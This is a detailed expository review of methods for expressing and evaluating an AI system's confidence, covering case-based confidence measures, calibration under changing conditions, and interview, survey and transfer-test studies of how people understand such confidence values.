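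A tie with the model's accuracy does not show that ICM can find errors. The support vector machine was right about 59 of the 76 patients, so a constant screen would score 59. ICM would also have scored 59 if it had doubted ten of the wrong diagnoses and ten of the right ones. On the ship, catching ten errors would be well worth ten false alarms. The rule could therefore hide either a real advantage of ICM or the lack of one. The digits are even less informative, because the three models made only 3 to 12 errors in 450 images.

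The researchers also varied the size of the memory while selecting ten cases each time. ICM remained accurate with about a tenth of the training data, roughly 135 digits or 23 patients. Ten "similar" patients are almost half of the 23 in memory, so a high score may reflect how easy the rule is to satisfy.

The 2020 paper also reports that ICM-3 reached 87% accuracy on the ship task in a separate 2017 study. If that study used the same scoring rule as the 2018 paper and an equally accurate network, a constant screen would have scored almost ten points higher. This comparison is uncertain because the two studies may have used different networks or different mixes of weather. The 87% does not mean that the advice was right 87% of the time, or that a displayed confidence of 87% would have been correct.

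### A simulated fraud analyst

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether similar past cases would help bank analysts check payments that a model had flagged as suspicious. The cases are displayed in a scatter plot, where closer points are more similar and colours show the true answers. The test simulated the analyst with a formula, which calculated confidence in an alert as the share of similar cases that had been fraud, with closer cases counting for more.

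They then ranked the alerts by this confidence and, separately, by the model's own score, and compared the two rankings using average precision, which is high when genuine cases are near the top of the list. For example, if the genuine cases among four alerts are in first and third place, the share of genuine cases so far is 1 out of 1 at first place and 2 out of 3 at third, and the average precision is the mean of these, 0.83. Because average precision depends only on the order, halving every confidence value would not change the result, so this test does not measure calibration either. Unlike the ICM rule, it gives no advantage to a constant confidence value.

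The researchers trained random forests on four data sets and averaged the results over numbers of similar cases from 1 to 500.

| Data set | Which ranking was better on average |
|---|---|
| Churn (customers who leave a company) | Mostly the simulated analyst's |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | Mostly the simulated analyst's |
| Fraud Detection (from a large Dutch bank) | Mostly the simulated analyst's |
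| Adult (people's incomes) | The model's |

On the Adult dataset, the simulated analyst did better only when the number of cases was within a narrow range. The researchers do not explain why, and say that some of their results are not yet well understood.

On Phoneme and Fraud Detection, the simulated analyst typically needed about 20 cases to beat the model. Weerts and colleagues suggest that a single similar case may not provide enough evidence. With one case, confidence can only be 0 or 1, so the alerts fall into two groups and their order within each group is left to chance. This is a problem for designs that show only the closest match. Twenty cases allow much finer distinctions and reduce the influence of any one unusual case.

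The choice of similarity function also affected the results. The researchers compared similarity between inputs with similarity between SHAP explanations, which divide a model's score among its inputs. Two payments can look alike but differ in the one amount that determines the model's score. Similarity between SHAP explanations worked best on every data set except Churn. A simulated analyst who counted the cases and ignored their distances did worst on all four data sets, which suggests that a count such as "16 of 20" omits useful information.

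### High probabilities and poor local records

The simulated analyst used the true answers of similar cases, as ICM does. An older study by Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, instead used local accuracy, the share of the most similar cases that the model classified correctly. They tested it on more than 1,900 faulty steel plates with seven types of fault, using a deliberately simple model that was right only a little over 70% of the time.

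The model labelled one plate "other faults" with a probability of 73.4%, but it was wrong. It had classified only one of the ten most similar plates correctly. The paper lists the closest five, all of which the model had also wrongly labelled "other faults", with probabilities of up to 86%. An operator who saw only the 73.4% would have had no warning. For another plate, both measures indicated that the answer was doubtful, with a probability of 33.4% and a local accuracy of two in ten.

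These are chosen examples, but the study also checked local accuracy across the data. The best version of local accuracy had a mean squared error of 0.166, which is a Brier score for whether the model is correct. Always showing 70% for a model that is right 70% of the time would give 0.21, so local accuracy did carry information about individual plates. The study does not report the same error for the model's own probabilities, so it shows that similar cases can reveal a misleading probability, but not whether local accuracy or the model's probability better predicts whether the model is correct overall.

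*CBR Confidence as a Basis for Confidence in Black Box Systems* (Gates, Kisby and Leake, 2019) found less support for using similar cases on their own. The researchers trained a neural network and a case-based system on the same data, and used the case-based system to judge how far the network could be trusted. All four data sets involved predicting a number, such as a student's grade, so they checked whether higher confidence went with smaller errors. The case-based system's confidence in its own answer was almost unrelated to the network's errors on three of the data sets, but very strongly related to smaller errors on the fourth.

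A weighted average of four indicators did best overall. It combined case-based confidence, the closeness of the two systems' answers, the range of problems the case-based system could solve, and the network's overall accuracy. The last two are the same for every output of a given pair of systems, so they cannot affect which outputs rank above others. Closeness had twelve times the weight of case-based confidence, so the useful signal was mostly whether two independent systems agreed. Gates and colleagues had no data set on which the network was accurate and the case-based system was not, which is where checking the network against similar cases would be most likely to mislead.

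### Joining similarity and calibration

Similar cases can give low confidence either because they ended in different ways or because there are hardly any of them. Houston and Cosma (2023), in *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty*, describe an input with seven measures, including how mixed the outcomes of its nearest neighbours are. From these they estimate the risk that the model will be wrong, and report that their method identified likely errors better than the model's own probabilities. An operator has reason to stay at the desk both when half of the similar evenings ended in a drift and when no similar evenings are on file, but only the second case suggests that the assistant needs more data.

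More recent methods build similarity into the score itself. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, proposes a replacement for softmax that uses two additional quantities:

score of an answer = (2 + q)^(d × its logit) ÷ sum of (2 + q)^(d × logit) over all answers

To find q, the software counts training cases from the nearest outwards until it reaches one that the model misclassified or gave a different answer from the current one. If that is the nearest case, q is 0. The quantity d is close to 1 when the nearest training case is very close, and falls to 0 when that case is further away than any comparable held-out case was from its own nearest training case. With tonight's logits of 2.2 and 0, the score for "under 5 m" would vary as follows.

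| Situation | q | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | – | – | 0.90 |
| Ten matching cases in a row, very close | 10 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Nearest case doesn't match | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Ten matching cases in a row, but distant | 10 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Nothing similar on file | any | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row shows how the method avoids a weakness of the ICM formula, which can give high confidence even when every stored case is far away. In the actual method, a small additional network learns both the logits and the distance measure, so the distance measure is as hard to interpret as other learned similarity functions.

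A later paper by the same author, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025), tests the method on language models that classify short texts. The system accepts an answer only if its estimated reliability is at least 95%. The table gives results for one of the two models, Phi-3.5. It was trained on film reviews for the first task, and the social media posts test it on unfamiliar text.

| Texts | Temperature scaling | Similarity-distance-magnitude |
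|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95% correct, 90% accepted | 99% correct, 68% accepted |
| Social media posts | 84% correct, 79% accepted | 100% correct, under 2% accepted |
| True or false statements | 88% correct, about 75% accepted | 100% correct, 12% accepted |

On unfamiliar text, temperature scaling accepted far more errors than the 95% target allows. The new method avoided these errors by rejecting almost everything. With the other language model, it accepted none of the answers to the true-or-false statements at 95%. A ship's assistant built this way would be safe off a new coast, but it would rarely tell the operator to leave.

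Part of this caution comes from the extra network. When Schmaltz gave temperature scaling a similar network, it accepted only 7% of the social media posts, and only 87% of those answers were correct. The results are promising, but they come from a single author at Reexpress AI, which publishes the software.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes measures for language models that rank outputs separately by their distance from the training data and by the model's probabilities, then merge the two ranks. A merged rank can show which of two outputs is more doubtful, but developers would still have to compare it with outcomes before presenting it as a probability.

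### Calibration when conditions change

Correcting scores works well when new data resemble the held-out data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), temperature scaling reduced an image classifier's expected calibration error from 4.16% to 1.14%. Ovadia and colleagues found that the error rises again as images become more distorted. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that under severe distortion, a corrected model can be worse calibrated than an uncorrected one. The benefit also varies by model. On a newly collected set of photographs, correction greatly improved the calibration of one network, ConvNeXt, but barely changed that of another, the Swin Transformer.

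*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted the temperature on clear satellite images and then added cloud. At the third level of cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, so confidence and accuracy still differed by about 40 percentage points on average. The paper also tested a final layer that uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that compares each input with a set of reference points. This layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

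If developers have inputs from the new conditions but no outcomes yet, they can recalibrate by giving more weight to the held-out cases that most resemble the new inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* says this requires that the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in the old and new conditions, and that the old data cover everything that occurs in the new ones. If the North Sea data contain no long swell, no weighting can show how the network performs in it. Developers can also prepare a model for such changes during training. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a training penalty that consistently reduced calibration error in its simulated tests.

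A failed sensor causes a different problem, because the input contains less information about the answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes this from the usual tests, in which the inputs change but still contain enough information to answer correctly. The loss of a ship's position reference may therefore need its own test, even if the assistant has done well in unusual weather.

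Case-based methods can adapt by replacing old cases with new ones. Van der Waa and colleagues tested this in a 2020 paper, using artificial data that changed abruptly after the first 100 cases. ICM-3 adjusted nearly as well as a random forest retrained after every new case. This test is harder than those on heart disease and digits, because a model that no longer fits the data makes many errors, and a screen that always showed the same confidence would score badly. However, ICM received the true answer to each case immediately. On the ship, the answer arrives after fifteen minutes, but a bank may wait months to learn that a payment was fraudulent, and until then its case memory will reflect the old conditions.

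### The missing reader

Weerts and colleagues' simulation shows how much information the similar cases contain, but not how much of it a person would use. The simulated analyst uses every case on the screen, weights each one exactly by its distance, and has no other information about the customer. A real analyst might stop after three cases, give too much weight to a memorable one, or recognise a type of fraud missing from the model's training data.

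Tests on data also don't measure the effect of wording. "75% likely to be correct" and "correct in 6 of 8 similar past cases" can express the same value, so any of these tests would score them the same. But an operator might find one of them more convincing, or might mistake the second for the assistant's own track record and leave the desk when they would have stayed after reading the first.

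## What operators and others say in interviews and surveys

In their 2018 workshop paper, van der Waa and colleagues at TNO describe interviews with five maritime experts, all potential users of the ship's assistant and none with any knowledge of machine learning. The interviews covered three confidence measures: ICM, which weighs the outcomes of similar past cases; the network's own softmax score; and Park's method, which trains a second model to predict whether the first one is right. The 2018 tests on data also compared ICM with Park's method.

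### The interviews with ship operators

Each session began in a simulated workplace, where the assistant made predictions for realistic scenarios and gave a confidence value with each prediction. The paper reports no decisions from the simulation, which served only as an introduction. The results come from the interview that followed.

The interviewer presented information in two stages. In the first, participants read a short description of each measure and rated their own understanding of it from 1 to 4. They then asked questions, which the experiment's supervisor used to rate their understanding. Next, they explained each measure in their own words, and a machine-learning expert rated the explanation. The second stage repeated these steps with three worked examples of each measure, in words and pictures. At the end, participants chose the measure they preferred and explained a given confidence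 value, and the expert checked whether this explanation matched any of the three measures.

All five participants believed they had at least a basic understanding of every measure. The supervisor and the expert disagreed with them about softmax and Park's method, but found that most had some understanding of ICM, and both rated it highest on average. Only one participant could not follow ICM's written description, and most could identify situations in which it would work well or badly.

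The participants struggled with softmax because they found it hard to see how a model could learn something and store it as numbers. They found it easier to connect a confidence value with past situations, perhaps because experienced operators judge the sea in much the same way. Their explanations of Park's method were the least accurate. Nearly all of them mistook it for a combination of ICM and a probability, which, according to the paper, is why three of the five tended to prefer it in the end. Yet when they explained a confidence value themselves, they described something close to ICM.

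Three votes out of five are weak evidence about operators in general. If each of the five had picked a measure at random, one of the three measures would have received at least three votes about 63% of the time. The ratings of understanding deserve more weight because both judges put ICM first. But the paper does not report whether either judge was independent of the team that designed ICM. The task also suits ICM, which can be mostly explained by saying that it finds similar evenings and checks how they ended, whereas a correct account of softmax needs logits and exponentials. An operator may also use a number well without being able to explain where it comes from.

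### Two operators who wanted no confidence value

Two of the five saw no use for a confidence value. They thought predictions should always be correct, and that the assistant should not show them otherwise.

No assistant can guarantee this, but a designer can get closer by having the assistant give advice only when its confidence is above a threshold. The operator would then see either "safe to leave" or nothing, and would stay at the desk if nothing appeared. The system still needs a good confidence value, but the designer decides in advance how much confidence is enough.

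A ship with divers in the water needs a higher confidence threshold than one waiting in open sea, because a missed drift would do more harm. An operator who sees only "safe to leave" can't apply that higher threshold. If a missed drift were always ten times as bad as a needless stay, the designer could set the threshold at 91% and the operator would lose nothing by not seeing the number. The five operators also differed about when they would want to see a confidence value, and van der Waa and colleagues conclude that designers should adapt explanations to the individual user.

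### Two accounts of the same interviews

In their 2020 article, van der Waa and colleagues summarise the interviews again, but the summary differs from the workshop paper in several ways.

| | 2018 workshop paper | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Five | "Several" |
| Measures compared with ICM | Softmax and Park's method | Softmax and Platt scaling |
| Best understood | ICM | ICM |
| Preferred measure | Park's method, by three of five, at the end | Softmax, after the descriptions |
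| Preferred explanations of examples | Not reported | ICM's, on average |
| Explaining unseen situations | Not reported | Easiest with ICM |
| No use for a confidence value | Two of five | Not reported |

For the details, the article cites the 2018 conference paper, but that paper contains no interviews and mentions a usability study only as a plan. The fuller account is in the workshop paper by van der Waa and colleagues, in volume 2068 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings.

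The different names for the third measure may not matter much, because both methods fit the same kind of S-shaped curve to the model's output. Platt scaling applies the curve to the raw output, while Park's method applies it to the gap between the two highest probabilities:

estimated probability of being correct = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × gap + b)))

In the earlier example, the softmax scores were 0.90 and 0.10, so the gap is 0.80. If a is 2 and b is −0.5, the result is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.1)), or 0.75, the same as with Platt scaling. A description for non-specialists would probably be much the same for either method. The 2020 article may use the better-known name. The researchers may also have had both methods in mind, because in the conference paper they used Platt scaling to produce the probabilities that Park's method needs.

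The preferences are harder to reconcile, but the timing of the questions may explain the difference. The article reports a preference for softmax in the first phase, when the operators had read only descriptions. The workshop paper reports their choice at the end, after they had seen the examples, and some may have changed their minds by then. The reasons are also compatible, since some operators in the article described their ideal measure as a combination of ICM and softmax, and the workshop paper reports that nearly all of them believed Park's method was such a combination.

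Neither text confirms this explanation. The workshop paper doesn't mention a question about preferences in the first stage, and the 2020 article doesn't say which measure the operators chose at the end or how many preferred softmax. One of the texts may also have mislabelled a measure. Both texts report that operators understood ICM best and that at least some preferred another measure, but only the article reports that operators preferred softmax.

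The article also gives the operators' reasons. They said confidence is difficult to estimate in their work, so they expected a measure of it to be very complex. Those who wanted to combine ICM with softmax liked the use of past cases but thought it too simple to be accurate by itself. Researchers can test this belief about accuracy. Neither account mentions showing the operators how often each measure had been right, and seeing this might have changed some preferences.

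### Explaining confidence in unseen situations

After the examples, the operators also explained how each measure would arrive at its values in situations they had not seen. According to the 2020 article, they could do this more easily for ICM than for the other two measures.

This requires an operator to apply the method to a new case, such as an evening with a westerly gale and a weak bow thruster, rather than repeat a description. For ICM, a good answer might be that the assistant will look for earlier gales with a weak thruster and check how far the ship drifted. For softmax, the operator has little basis for an answer, because the description doesn't cover what the network has learned about gales.

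But an operator could give this answer about ICM without knowing whether the confidence would be high or low. The confidence depends on which evenings are in the case memory and how the similarity function treats a weak thruster. The article shows that operators could describe the method, but not that they could predict its results, because it reports no scores for this step and no comparison of the answers with the values the measures would have produced.

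### Forty people and a self-driving car

The 2020 article also includes an online survey of 40 people aged 24 to 64, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents imagined using a car that drives itself perfectly in most situations but not in others, which the survey didn't define. In the scenario, they have used the car for several years and are on a familiar road when it advises them to turn on automatic driving and shows its confidence in this advice.

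The participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how important three kinds of information would be in deciding whether to follow the car's advice. All three received high ratings, but the ratings differed (χ²(2) = 16.77, p < 0.001). Past experience with the car's advice (Z = 3.71, p < 0.001) and predictions about conditions ahead, such as the weather (Z = 2.89, p = 0.004), both mattered more to them than understanding how the car calculates its confidence. This slightly weakens the researchers' case for ICM, because they treat an understandable method as one of its main advantages.

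Participants then ranked five ways of presenting the advice. The rankings again differed by more than chance would explain (χ²(4) = 39.38, p < 0.001), and the researchers compared each pair.

| Information with the advice | Ranked significantly above |
|---|---|
| General summary of past experience | Predicted conditions (p = 0.019), summary plus specific case (p = 0.001), no information (p < 0.001) |
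| Present situation | Predicted conditions (p = 0.045), summary plus specific case (p = 0.006), no information (p < 0.001) |
| Predicted conditions | No information (p = 0.001) |
| General summary plus one specific past case | No information (p = 0.023) |
| No further information | – |

Each of the ten comparisons could produce a false positive. A common precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. At that threshold, the general summary would still rank above the summary with a specific case, but neither leading format would still have a significant advantage over predicted conditions.

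Survey participants liked a summary of past experience, but they ranked it lower when it came with a specific case. This only partly supports the article's conclusion, which states that participants especially liked explanations that refer to past experiences and highlight specific ones.

The survey can't show why. In the specific case, the car's advice had turned out to be wrong, so participants may have disliked the reminder of failure more than the detail, or they may have preferred the shorter text. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed another format with a specific case in which the advice had been right. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They argue that designers should still show contradictory cases because people tend to ignore them.

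The researchers also conclude that ICM matches what people want from a confidence measure. But the survey didn't include a softmax score or a calibrated probability as an alternative, so it can't show that people prefer similar cases to either. The favourite format summarised how the car's own past advice had turned out, which ICM doesn't calculate because it doesn't use what the system advised at the time.

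Participants wanted information about the present situation even though the car's confidence was high and they said they trusted it. Van der Waa and colleagues think people may want to form their own judgement and keep a sense of control. On a ship, this would be a reason to show the current wind and thruster load beside the confidence value, along with the features that make the selected past evenings similar to tonight.

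### Drinkers and patients

Researchers have collected ratings of case-based explanations since at least 2003, when Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey published a Dublin study, *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*. Their system used details of a visit to the pub, such as its length and the amount of alcohol drunk, to predict whether a drinker was over the legal limit. Participants rated how convincing they found predictions shown with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation. Case-based explanations scored significantly better than rules.

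The subject may have helped, because most adults can judge whether two evenings in a pub are alike and so can check a similar case against their own experience. With a rule, they have to accept a cut-off that they may have no way of checking. Ship operators have comparable experience of weather and thrusters, but a member of the public looking at two hospital records has no such experience to draw on.

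In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) supplemented the similar case with a measure of confidence and a short text on how the case's details relate to the prediction. In their preliminary evaluation, warnings that the system was uncertain appeared to damage users' confidence.

Whether this is a problem depends on which predictions the users lost confidence in. A warning about a doubtful prediction should reduce confidence in that prediction. If the ship's assistant warns that two very similar evenings ended in a drift, an operator who hesitates to leave has understood the warning correctly. The warning is harmful if the operator also starts to doubt the advice on calm evenings, when the assistant is nearly always right. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need separate ratings for doubtful and well-supported predictions.

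*An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Doyle, Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) describes a system that advises on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection common in small children. It shows a past case that supports its recommendation, a text on the relevant details and an estimate of confidence. A less similar case can be more persuasive. If doctors admitted an earlier child with slightly milder symptoms, that is a stronger argument for admitting this child than if they had admitted one with identical symptoms. On a ship, a past evening with slightly more wind, when the vessel still held its position, would be a stronger argument for leaving than one with the same wind.

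A summary by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson in *Cases are King* reports that participants preferred cases selected in this way for bronchiolitis, but not for blood alcohol or a third subject. It also reports that adding a case with the opposite outcome had little effect overall, but that participants found it useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong. Operators who already doubt the advice may also value opposing cases.

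### Showing how the system found the case

*Cases are King* also reports a new experiment at Indiana University, which tested whether people rate a case-based explanation more highly when they can see how the system found the case. It again used the blood-alcohol task, with 85 past cases. One group entered all the details of a pub visit at once. For two other groups, the system narrowed the search by asking questions one by one, in a different order for each group. Gates and colleagues expected the questions to make the search more transparent and so raise the ratings.

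Participants saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, and nobody told them which. Each prediction came with one of four explanations: the most similar case alone, that case with a table of similarities and differences, that case with the same comparison in words, or that case beside the most similar case with the opposite outcome. They rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future. The analysis covers 89 people. Most were young and well educated, and about 90% had a background in science or technology.

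The form of the explanation significantly affected the ratings, but the way the system found the case had no significant effect on any of them. The version with an opposing case scored lowest, about 0.3 to 0.4 points below the version with a table on each of the three questions. The other three forms did not differ significantly from one another. Participants generally liked case-based explanations, and none of the four forms was unpopular.

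Gates and colleagues find this encouraging for systems that use a neural network to judge similarity, because people may feel that a system explains its decisions just as well when its search is opaque. That seems reasonable for pub visits, where participants could judge the match themselves. Extending it to a ship is riskier, because an operator who doesn't know that the similarity function ignores a failing thruster may find its choice of evenings convincing and so rate a misleading explanation highly.

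### Why people dislike contrary cases

Participants in the car survey ranked a summary lower when it came with a failure, the Dublin users lost confidence after warnings, and the Indiana participants gave the lowest ratings to explanations with an opposing case. These three studies differ in their tasks and methods, and only the Indiana experiment varied the opposing case on its own. But together they suggest that a designer who follows people's ratings will tend to remove evidence against the advice.

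In the earlier ship example, the vessel stayed within 5 metres on six of the eight similar evenings but drifted further on the two most similar ones. A screen that listed only the six good evenings would probably look more convincing, but the operator would leave without knowing about the two that mattered most.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) shows that supporting cases can also make errors look better. In two experiments with 349 people, participants judged a neural network's mistakes to be more correct when the system explained them with similar cases. They did notice when errors became frequent, and trusted the network less once its error rate rose above about 4%, but an operator deciding whether to leave the desk needs to spot an individual error.

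### What a stated preference is evidence for

Interviews and surveys can reveal needs that a designer has overlooked. Tests on data would not have shown that two out of five operators rejected confidence values altogether, or that drivers wanted to see the present situation even when the car's confidence was high. Preferences also affect whether people use a system. Operators may ignore even a well-calibrated measure if they find it too simple to believe.

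A preference is weaker evidence when people misunderstand what they are choosing. The operators who chose Park's method thought it included similar past cases, so a designer can infer from their choice that they want past cases combined with a probability, but not that they want Park's method. Asking people to explain their choice, as the TNO researchers did, is therefore more informative than counting votes.

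Preferences are also weak evidence about decisions. An explanation should be convincing when the advice is correct and unconvincing when it is wrong, but average ratings combine these opposite effects. As an example with invented figures, suppose participants rate two formats on a five-point scale and half of the advice is wrong.

| Format | Rating when advice is correct | Rating when advice is wrong | Average |
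|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting cases only | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Supporting and opposing cases | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Supporting cases alone score 0.8 points higher on average than the other format, but they hardly help people tell good advice from bad. The other format scores lower mostly because people rightly find it less convincing when the advice is wrong.

The Indiana experiment included incorrect predictions, which such a comparison needs. Whether a prediction was correct affected all three ratings, and Gates and colleagues think incorrect predictions probably received lower ratings, although they say they can't be sure. They don't report ratings for correct and incorrect predictions separately for each form of explanation, so the opposing case, which participants liked least, may still have been the most useful of the four for finding errors.

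## Tests of whether people can predict confidence in a new situation

The ship operators in the TNO interviews explained how ICM would handle unseen situations, but the published accounts don't show whether they could have predicted its confidence values. A transfer test checks this by comparing people's predictions with what a model does.

### How a transfer test works

In the learning phase, participants see inputs, each with the model's output or confidence and an explanation. In the test phase, they see new inputs without explanations and predict the model's output or confidence for each one. The researchers count how many predictions match the model. A comparison group sees the same examples without explanations, because people can learn a lot from examples alone.

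The details affect how much the result means. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe four precautions that no earlier test had combined:

- The explained inputs differ from the test inputs, so an explanation can't give away the answer.
- A baseline shows how well people do with unexplained examples.
- The model is wrong as often as it is right, so people can't succeed by guessing the true answer.
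- Participants must answer every question, so an explanation that covers only a few inputs gains no advantage.

Some tests of prediction don't meet the first condition. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted a model's output for a text while looking at the explanation for that text. This measures whether people can read an explanation, but doesn't show whether they could predict the output without it.

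Asking people whether an explanation is clear is a weaker test. An operator might find "The assistant is less confident in rough weather" clear but not know whether a long, low swell on a windless evening counts as rough.

Researchers can ask people to predict the model's confidence or its accuracy, and the right answers differ if the model is overconfident. An operator who correctly predicts a score of 0.97 still needs to know how often advice with that score is right before deciding whether to act on it.

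### Predicting when a model will be uncertain

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether people could predict a model's uncertainty. The study used Bayesian neural networks, which work with a range of plausible values for their internal weights instead of a single set. The network is less certain when those values lead to different predictions.

Their method, CLUE, produces a counterfactual explanation, which shows how an input would have to differ for the result to change. It looks for an altered input that makes this total as small as possible:

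network's uncertainty about the altered input + distance from the original input

The distance term keeps the change small. To keep the altered input realistic, the search uses a second network that has learned to generate inputs like those in the data. If the ship's assistant were uncertain tonight, CLUE might show the same evening with a 1-metre swell instead of a 3-metre one, which would suggest that the swell caused the uncertainty.

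In the user study, each question showed one input on which the network was uncertain and one on which it was certain. Participants then judged whether the network would be certain about a third input. The questions covered criminal reoffending and law students' academic performance. The four versions of the survey differed only in how the researchers obtained the "certain" example. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version, which had 18 questions.

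| Source of the "certain" example | All questions | Network was certain | Network was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| A similar real case chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| A real case chosen at random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 53% | 21% | 93% |

Local sensitivity also alters the input, but it takes only one step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest, which can produce unrealistic inputs. It did worse than a random example.

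CLUE's advantage came almost entirely from inputs on which the network was certain. Judging from the percentages, ten of the 18 questions used such inputs, so always answering "certain" would have scored 56%. With a random example, participants answered "uncertain" to about 83% of the questions, probably because, in building the survey, the researchers had another participant match each test input with a similar uncertain example. CLUE's example showed which difference between the two affected the network's certainty.

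A similar real case chosen by a person helped participants no more than a random one, which is a reason for caution about case-based explanations. However, the person who chose it had not seen the test input, and participants saw only one such case, whereas ICM would normally show several with their outcomes.

CLUE differed significantly from each alternative (p < 0.0001), although Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may not have met the statistical test's assumption of independence. A larger limitation for comparing formats is that no group saw a plain probability with each example.

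They also ran a smaller study with handwritten digits. They removed most sevens with a dash through the stem and most fours with a closed top from the training data, which made the network uncertain about such digits. Five graduate students saw examples labelled "certain" or "uncertain", and classified 67% of new digits correctly. Another five also saw CLUE's altered versions of the uncertain digits, and classified 88% correctly. Each student answered ten questions, so the gap is about ten answers out of 50. The labelled examples alone still helped, presumably because a dash is easy to notice when several uncertain sevens have one.

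### Choosing the input with the highest confidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, asked people to compare a model's confidence across inputs. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes the same experiment and adds an analysis of participants' comments.

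The experiment had 180 participants. Half worked with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and half with one that predicts whether an employee will leave a company. In each half, 30 people saw a table of example cases, 30 saw a chart and 30 saw no explanation. Each participant answered ten questions, each asking which of three people the model would be most confident about.

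One table, for example, described a 63-year-old service worker. The model was 57.8% confident that this person earned less than $50,000. Its confidence would be 42.1% if the same person had a skilled specialty and 30.1% if they were a manager. The question then showed a service worker, a manager and a skilled specialist who were all 25 and had more education, and the right answer was the service worker. The chart gave the same information by plotting confidence against occupation.

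Confidence here was the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. A gap of 57.8% means the more likely answer had a probability of about 79%, so a reader who mistook the gap for a probability would think the model was much less sure than it was.

A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero. The table below lists the effect sizes for these scores.

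| Prediction | Table against no explanation | Chart against no explanation | Chart against table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.41 (p = 0.005) | 0.62 (p < 0.001) | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Leaving the company | 0.85 (p < 0.001) | 0.87 (p < 0.001) | 0.03 (p = 0.86) |

These effects are rank correlations. An effect of 0.41 means that a randomly chosen person with the table scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. An effect of 0.87 raises this to about 93%.

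The effects are large, but the comparison group saw only the inputs and predicted answers, without confidence values. Random guessing among three options would lose one point per question on average, so the best strategy for someone with no information about confidence was to decline to answer and score zero. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply information about confidence to new inputs, but not that counterfactuals teach them more than the same number of ordinary examples with confidence values would.

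Transfer was also easier because the model was a logistic regression, in which each attribute adds a fixed amount to the score. If changing a person's occupation from management to service work raises the model's confidence, it does so for everyone with the same predicted answer. In a neural network, the effect could depend on other attributes, such as age.

In the income task, participants trusted the model more with the chart than with the table and were more satisfied with it, but they did not understand the model significantly better. These results may be less certain than they look, because the researchers seem to have counted each person's eight ratings as separate observations. With 30 people per group, the reported effect of 0.28 for satisfaction would normally give a p-value of about 0.06, but the paper reports p < 0.001. In the other task, neither trust nor satisfaction differed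 significantly between the two formats.

### How people reasoned from examples

In the comments Le and colleagues collected, about nine in ten correct explanations for attributes with separate categories, such as occupation, relied on the examples without mentioning any general pattern. To answer, participants found the matching category and read off its confidence.

This approach failed when an attribute was a number. The model's confidence that an employee would leave rose steadily as the daily pay rate fell. One participant had seen an example with a rate of 400 and high confidence, and then had to choose among employees on 200, 201 and 247. They picked 247 because it was closest to 400, but the right answer was 200.

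Other participants wouldn't apply an example to a different person. One had seen a sales representative in the explanation and a laboratory technician in the question, and doubted that the same pattern would apply to both. Participants made 21 comments of this kind with the table and none with the chart. They declined to answer 15 times with the chart, and three times with the table, because a value was outside the plotted range.

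Le and colleagues conclude that designers should be careful about using examples to explain numerical attributes, unless the model itself is case-based. This exception supports ICM, which calculates confidence roughly by looking for the nearest example. An operator who predicts ICM's confidence in this way is using the right method, even if they choose the wrong examples. The same method would be a mistake if confidence followed a straight line.

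### Prototypes and other explanations

Hase and Bansal compared how well five types of explanation helped people predict a model's answers, but did not ask about its confidence. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates, using film reviews and the same kind of income data as Le and colleagues.

One of the five methods was case-based. It used a prototype model, which compares each input with a fixed set of stored examples and gives the answer of the closest one. Participants saw this example and the features that made it similar to the input. Another method, LIME, approximates the model's behaviour near one input with a weighted sum to show how much each feature counts. The third used short rules, the fourth used step-by-step changes that reverse the prediction, and the fifth combined the other four.

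The researchers ran two tests. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while answering. In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output after a given change to the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one.

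| Explanation | Change in forward simulation | Change in counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | −2.6 points | +9.5 points |
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
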